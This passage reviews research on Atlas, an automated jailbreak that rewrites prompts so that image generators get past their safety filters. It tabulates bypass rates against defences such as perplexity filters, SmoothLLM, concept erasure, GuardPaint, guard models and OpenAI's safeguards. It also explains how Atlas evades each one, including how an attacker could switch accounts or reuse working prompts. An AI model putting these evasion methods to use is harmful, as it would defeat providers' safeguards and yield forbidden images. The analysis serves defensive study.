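Dong and colleagues also tested Atlas against five defenses beyond ordinary safety filters. A perplexity filter and SmoothLLM try to detect attack prompts. UCE, SafeGen and POSI change the generator or the request to make the picture harmless, without refusing any requests.

| Defense | Method | Bypass rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in filter only | Compares the image with forbidden concepts | 100% | 7.04 |
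| Perplexity filter | Rejects improbable text | 100% | 7.76 |
| SmoothLLM (insert) | Adds random characters to copies of the prompt | 92% | 13.72 |
| SmoothLLM (swap) | Replaces random characters | 88% | 12.50 |
| SmoothLLM (patch) | Replaces a run of neighbouring characters | 94% | 11.57 |
| UCE | Edits the generator's weights | 94% | 5.54 |
| SafeGen | Edits the generator's weights | 82% | 16.72 |
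| POSI | Rewrites the prompt | 81% | 12.55 |

For the perplexity filter and SmoothLLM, the researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and left its built-in filter on.

### Perplexity filtering

A language model reads a prompt as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability based on the tokens before it. For a prompt of *N* tokens *w*₁ to *w*_N, perplexity is

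PPL = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁) )

Atlas's average perplexity of 38 against the built-in filter means that GPT-2, the language model used for the measurement, predicted each token about as well as if it were choosing among 38 equally likely ones. Atlas's average was between 28 and 39 against every filter in this comparison, including DALL·E 3's.

Dong and colleagues set the cut-off at the highest perplexity of any of the 200 original sensitive prompts. Any prompt at least as fluent as the least fluent of those therefore passed, and Atlas needed less than one extra query per target.

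A cut-off strict enough to stop SneakyPrompt would probably refuse many ordinary users while still letting Atlas through. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of prompts for testing image safety, reports a mean perplexity of 2,587 for I2P, the collection of real users' prompts. SneakyPrompt's average is 860, a third of that. People often write image prompts as strings of keywords and style terms, to which a language model trained on ordinary prose assigns low probability. The two averages may not be directly comparable, and a few extreme prompts can inflate either one.

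The fluency of Atlas's prompts may also depend on the text it starts from. Dongdong Yang and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 488 for its successful prompts, again with GPT-2. They started from I2P prompts, and Atlas may have kept some of their keyword style.

### Random changes to the prompt

SmoothLLM, a defense designed for chatbots, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly alters characters in each, and compares the responses. The idea is that many jailbreak prompts depend on an exact string of characters and stop working when a few of them change. To adapt it to image generators, Dong and colleagues generated images from the altered prompts and used the built-in filter's verdicts to decide whether a set fraction of the copies were jailbreaks.

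Atlas's prompts don't depend on exact wording. Misspelling "loyal companion" in the police-dog prompt still leaves a sentence that suggests a dog. The defense also relies on the built-in filter, which Atlas can already get past, so a random change to the prompt helps only when it happens to produce a picture the filter detects.

SmoothLLM slowed the search. Atlas needed between 64% and 95% more queries, though Dong and colleagues call the increase minor. The provider also has to generate several images for each request, because SmoothLLM checks several altered copies of the prompt. These attack tests don't measure how the random typos in those copies affect harmless requests.

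### Erasing concepts and rewriting requests

UCE and SafeGen are forms of concept erasure, which changes a generator's weights so it no longer readily produces a given kind of content. UCE edits the layers that connect words to the picture. To erase cats, for example, it would redirect the word "cat" towards something else while roughly preserving the effect of other words. SafeGen works on the visual side, training the generator to spoil explicit pictures as they form, whatever the prompt's wording. POSI leaves the generator unchanged and uses a language model to rewrite the user's prompt into a safer one.

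The difference between UCE and SafeGen probably explains much of the gap between their results. UCE's edits start from particular words, and Atlas is best at finding other words. It needed fewer queries against UCE than against the built-in filter, and three times as many against SafeGen.

All three defenses return a picture instead of a refusal. A harmless version of the request can still score above 0.26 on CLIPScore, which would end the search under Atlas's usual stopping rule. For these tests, Dong and colleagues added a check by two detectors, NudeNet and Q16. If the detectors found nothing harmful, the mutation agent kept rewriting, now aiming to restore the forbidden content.

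The 94%, 82% and 81% rates are therefore better evidence of harmful output than the headline bypass rates, which only required a prompt to pass the filter and produce a matching picture. They are also harder to reconcile with the July 2026 re-run, in which Dongdong Yang and colleagues also tested SafeGen and Atlas succeeded on 9% of prompts. The difference between CLIP and a nudity detector can't explain the gap by itself, because the original test also used detectors. Q16 flags a wider range of images than NudeNet, which may explain part of the gap, and the re-run may also have used Atlas without the extra check.

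Even without an attack, UCE fails to stop many violent prompts from producing violent pictures. Zhang and colleagues used it to erase several kinds of risky content from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at once. The share of violent prompts that produced a violent picture fell from 74% to 38%, and a CLIP-based score of how well pictures match their prompts fell from 30.97 to 29.65. RECE, a related method, cut the violent share to 20% but lowered the score further, to 28.35.

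### What Dong and colleagues proposed

The Atlas paper suggests four defenses, including adversarial training, which adds known jailbreak prompts to a filter's training data. A provider could generate many such prompts by running Atlas on its own model. Dong and colleagues concede that examples never cover every possible prompt, and they expect an arms race. Retraining also can't improve a filter that relies on a fixed word list, and the next run of Atlas would learn how the new filter behaves from its responses.

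Certified robustness would rely on a mathematical guarantee instead of examples. In randomized smoothing, one such method, a classifier judges many noisy versions of an input and takes the most common verdict. If that verdict wins by a large enough margin, no change to the input below a certain size can reverse it. The difficulty is defining size. A guarantee for small shifts in an embedding, or for a few altered characters, doesn't cover a sentence that Atlas has completely rewritten. SmoothLLM uses the same idea but has no guarantee that covers such rewrites, and its results give little reason for optimism.

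Their third suggestion is unlearning, the broader family of methods that includes UCE and SafeGen. Dong and colleagues write that these methods already outperform conventional filters, but their results don't clearly support this. Atlas got past a plain text classifier 82% to 90% of the time, about as often as it got past SafeGen and less often than it got past UCE. Atlas also had a harder task in the unlearning tests, where the image had to be harmful to count as a success, so the comparison if anything favors SafeGen and UCE.

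### Blocking accounts

The last proposal is to block users who repeatedly trigger the filter. Dong and colleagues give no measurements for it, but their other results suggest it would hinder Atlas more than any defense in the table.

Atlas learns from failed queries, and each search starts with a request that the filter blocks. A provider that closed accounts after three blocks would therefore stop a single account by its third target at the latest, unless the attacker skipped the original requests. Later queries can also be blocked. On DALL·E 3, Atlas averaged between 13 and 15 queries per target, depending on which of the paper's conflicting figures is right, and apparently succeeded on 68 targets. If the average covers only the successes, Atlas used roughly 900 to 1,000 queries on those targets and up to 60 on each target it gave up on. Some of these queries weren't blocked but produced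 a picture that strayed from the request.

Using several accounts would weaken this defense considerably. Atlas keeps its memory on the attacker's machine, so the attacker can switch accounts without losing what Atlas has learned. If a search sets off the filter 12 times and the provider allows three blocks per account, the attacker needs four accounts. The defense then depends on how expensive new accounts are, what identity checks they require, and whether the provider can link accounts through payment details or through runs of prompts with nearly the same meaning.

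Re-used prompts are a bigger gap, because one account can do the searching and another can submit only the prompts that worked. Every such prompt passed the text filters again in the original tests, and about 70% passed again on DALL·E 3, so the second account would trigger few blocks. A provider could respond by tracing blocked prompts to later prompts that succeeded on related requests, then adding the successful prompts to its filter.

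A three-strikes rule would also penalize innocent users. Stable Diffusion's filter kept blocking harmless pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit, so someone asking for them would soon have reached three strikes. Checking whether a user closely rewrites the prompt after each block would be fairer than a simple count, although honest users also reword refused requests.

### Repairing the picture while it forms

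Prompt filters and image filters do nothing while the generator is removing noise. *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness by adding a model, the auditor, that checks the half-finished picture near the end of that process. By default it checks the last two steps, since earlier pictures are too noisy to judge.

If the auditor finds nudity or violence, it marks the suspect area, and a second model paints five replacements for that area alone. The auditor then scores each one:

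*u* = max(0, *S* − *S*₀ − 0.01) · *B*

Here *S* is the safety score of the repaired picture, *S*₀ that of the unrepaired one, and *B* the auditor's confidence that the repair suppressed the harmful content. A repair that looks bad or strays too far from the prompt scores zero. The system inserts the repair with the highest score and lets the generator finish. If all five score zero, the generator continues from the original picture. Dhoot and colleagues chose this rule to protect image quality, but it means GuardPaint can detect a harmful picture and still deliver it.

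Dhoot and colleagues tested GuardPaint against SneakyPrompt, DACA, Ring-A-Bell and two other attacks, but not against Atlas. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DACA's success rate fell from 8.25% to 1.94% and SneakyPrompt's from 7.00% to 1.79%. The effect was weaker on newer models. On FLUX.1-dev, SneakyPrompt's rate fell only from 8.25% to 6.99%. The researchers describe another attack's drop on Stable Diffusion XL, from 5.25% to 3.92%, as a reduction "to near zero", which overstates the change. All the starting rates were low. The researchers copied them from an existing benchmark, so some of the change could come from differences between the two set-ups.

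GuardPaint reduces picture quality only slightly by the paper's measures, which moved by no more than 0.05. In a separate test, the auditor correctly recognised 97% of safe pictures but only 78% of those with nudity. A false alarm leads to an attempted repair instead of a refusal, which is gentler on the user. The larger drawback is time, since repairs add seven or eight seconds per checked step on the older models and about 20 on FLUX.1-dev.

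Atlas would probably interact with GuardPaint much as it did with UCE and SafeGen. A repaired picture keeps most of the requested scene, so it could satisfy Atlas's standard stopping rule even though the harmful part is gone. With the added detectors, Atlas would keep trying and might find pictures that the auditor fails to recognise as harmful.

All five researchers who wrote the 2025 Atlas paper have since worked on a defense. Dhoot and colleagues cite it, under the title *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2026), as a method that steers the image during generation without changing the base model's weights.

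### Filters on a wider range of content

Most tests in this field concentrate on sexual images. Zhang and colleagues built T2I-RiskyPrompt, a set of 6,432 human-checked prompts covering 14 kinds of content, including violence, crime, copyrighted characters and political figures. They ran these prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted a failure if at least one of two images showed the risky content.

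| Filter | All 14 kinds | Explicit sexual content | Bloody content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 98% | 68% |
| Word list | 12% | 2% | 12% |
| Text classifier | 25% | 1% | 26% |
| CLIP-based image classifier | 66% | 17% | 67% |
| Q16 image classifier | 51% | 83% | 18% |
| All four together | 9% | 0% | 11% |

Zhang and colleagues print 17% as the text classifier's overall figure, but their own 14 results average 25%.

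The CLIP-based classifier caught most sexual images but almost no images of blood, while Q16 did roughly the reverse, so combining filters helps a great deal. The word list did well partly because the researchers wrote it for the benchmark's categories. Every prompt in the test was risky, so the test did not measure how many harmless requests the filters would refuse, such as a request for a picture of a hot dog when a word list forbids "dog".

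The benchmark includes five attacks but not Atlas. The three most similar to Atlas, DACA and two others, rewrite prompts with a language model. They did well against the text classifier because metaphor and indirect description convey the meaning without the usual signals. The word list, by contrast, was weak against invented words. Combining all the filters reduced successful attacks but did not eliminate them.

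Zhang and colleagues also compared nine ways of changing the generator or guiding its output. Stronger protection usually meant worse pictures. MACE, one of the most protective, lowered the CLIP-based score for how well pictures match their prompts from 30.97 to 25.08, a much larger drop than UCE caused. Newer generators are also harder to protect. Without any defense, Stable Diffusion 3 produced risky pictures for 92% of the prompts, compared with 79% for version 1.4.

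### Guard models that read for intent

A guard model is a language model that classifies requests as acceptable or unacceptable. In principle, it is well suited to detecting Atlas's style of attack because it can make the same inferences from a prompt as the image generator. For example, a capable guard model will infer that a police officer's loyal companion who helps catch criminals is probably a dog.

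Dongdong Yang and colleagues tested two guard models against Atlas itself. The first, Qwen3Guard, labels text as safe or unsafe. Atlas succeeded against it on 67% of the nudity prompts and 41% of the violence prompts. In the same nudity test, Atlas succeeded on only 28% against the much smaller text classifier. Qwen3Guard was trained for conversations with chatbots, which may explain why it missed so many descriptions of pictures. The second, GuardT2I, translates the prompt's embedding back into plain language to expose disguised words, then examines the result. Atlas still succeeded on 41% of the violence prompts, and SneakyPrompt on 64%. All these prompts were harmful, so the tests don't measure how often the guards refuse harmless ones.

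*Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) proposes a Latent Intent Guard. Its test is more useful because the 400 prompts mix attacks with ordinary requests, which lets it measure both the attacks caught and the harmless requests refused. The attacks include prompts from I2P and from the paper's own method, which gets a generator to write harmful instructions inside a picture. The test therefore covers a different threat from Atlas.

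### Current commercial models

OpenAI now uses this kind of model in its products. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model first checks each request against the company's policies. A second model then examines everything sent to the generator, as well as the finished picture before the user sees it. This second model can read both text and images, and OpenAI trained it to reason about a prompt's intent.

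OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts it had written to produce forbidden images. With the larger of the two 2.5 models, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a forbidden image that reached the user. The last rate was 1.41% for the smaller model and 1.64% for the previous version, but the differences were not statistically significant.

The safeguards blocked 89.1% of the prompts for sexual content and let 0.52% through. They were weakest on wrongdoing such as crime, where they let 2.86% through. About one in five of the prompts in that category that did not produce a safe picture got past every check.

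OpenAI's tests didn't include Atlas. They used a fixed set of prompts, whereas Atlas changes its prompt after every failure. If each new attempt had an independent 1.09% chance of success, at least one of 60 attempts would succeed about 48% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a request that fails once may fail every time, so this calculation only illustrates how much higher the success rate per attacker can be than the rate per prompt.

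Suspending accounts would limit those attempts. In the part of the card on biological risks, OpenAI says it suspends accounts in some cases of repeated misuse. OpenAI announced a newer model on 4 November in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), and its *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for that model.

Google describes its safeguards in more general terms. In its *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* model card, Google DeepMind mentions a range of safety evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It adds on the product page, where the model is also called Nano Banana 2, that it filters and labels training data and puts an invisible SynthID watermark in each image. OpenAI uses the same watermark, which helps people identify AI-generated images later but doesn't stop Atlas from obtaining them. The closest direct test is the re-run on Gemini 3 Pro, another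 Google model, where Atlas succeeded on 5% of the prompts.

OpenAI doesn't report how often its system refuses harmless requests. Without that figure, a low rate of forbidden pictures is hard to judge, because a system that refused everything would produce none. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Nano Banana Pro*, a user in the lingerie and sleepwear trade complained that the filter kept blocking ordinary product pictures. One complaint can't establish a rate, but even a low rate would affect many people. OpenAI says its users create 4 billion images a week, so wrongly refusing one request in a hundred would block about 40 million images a week.
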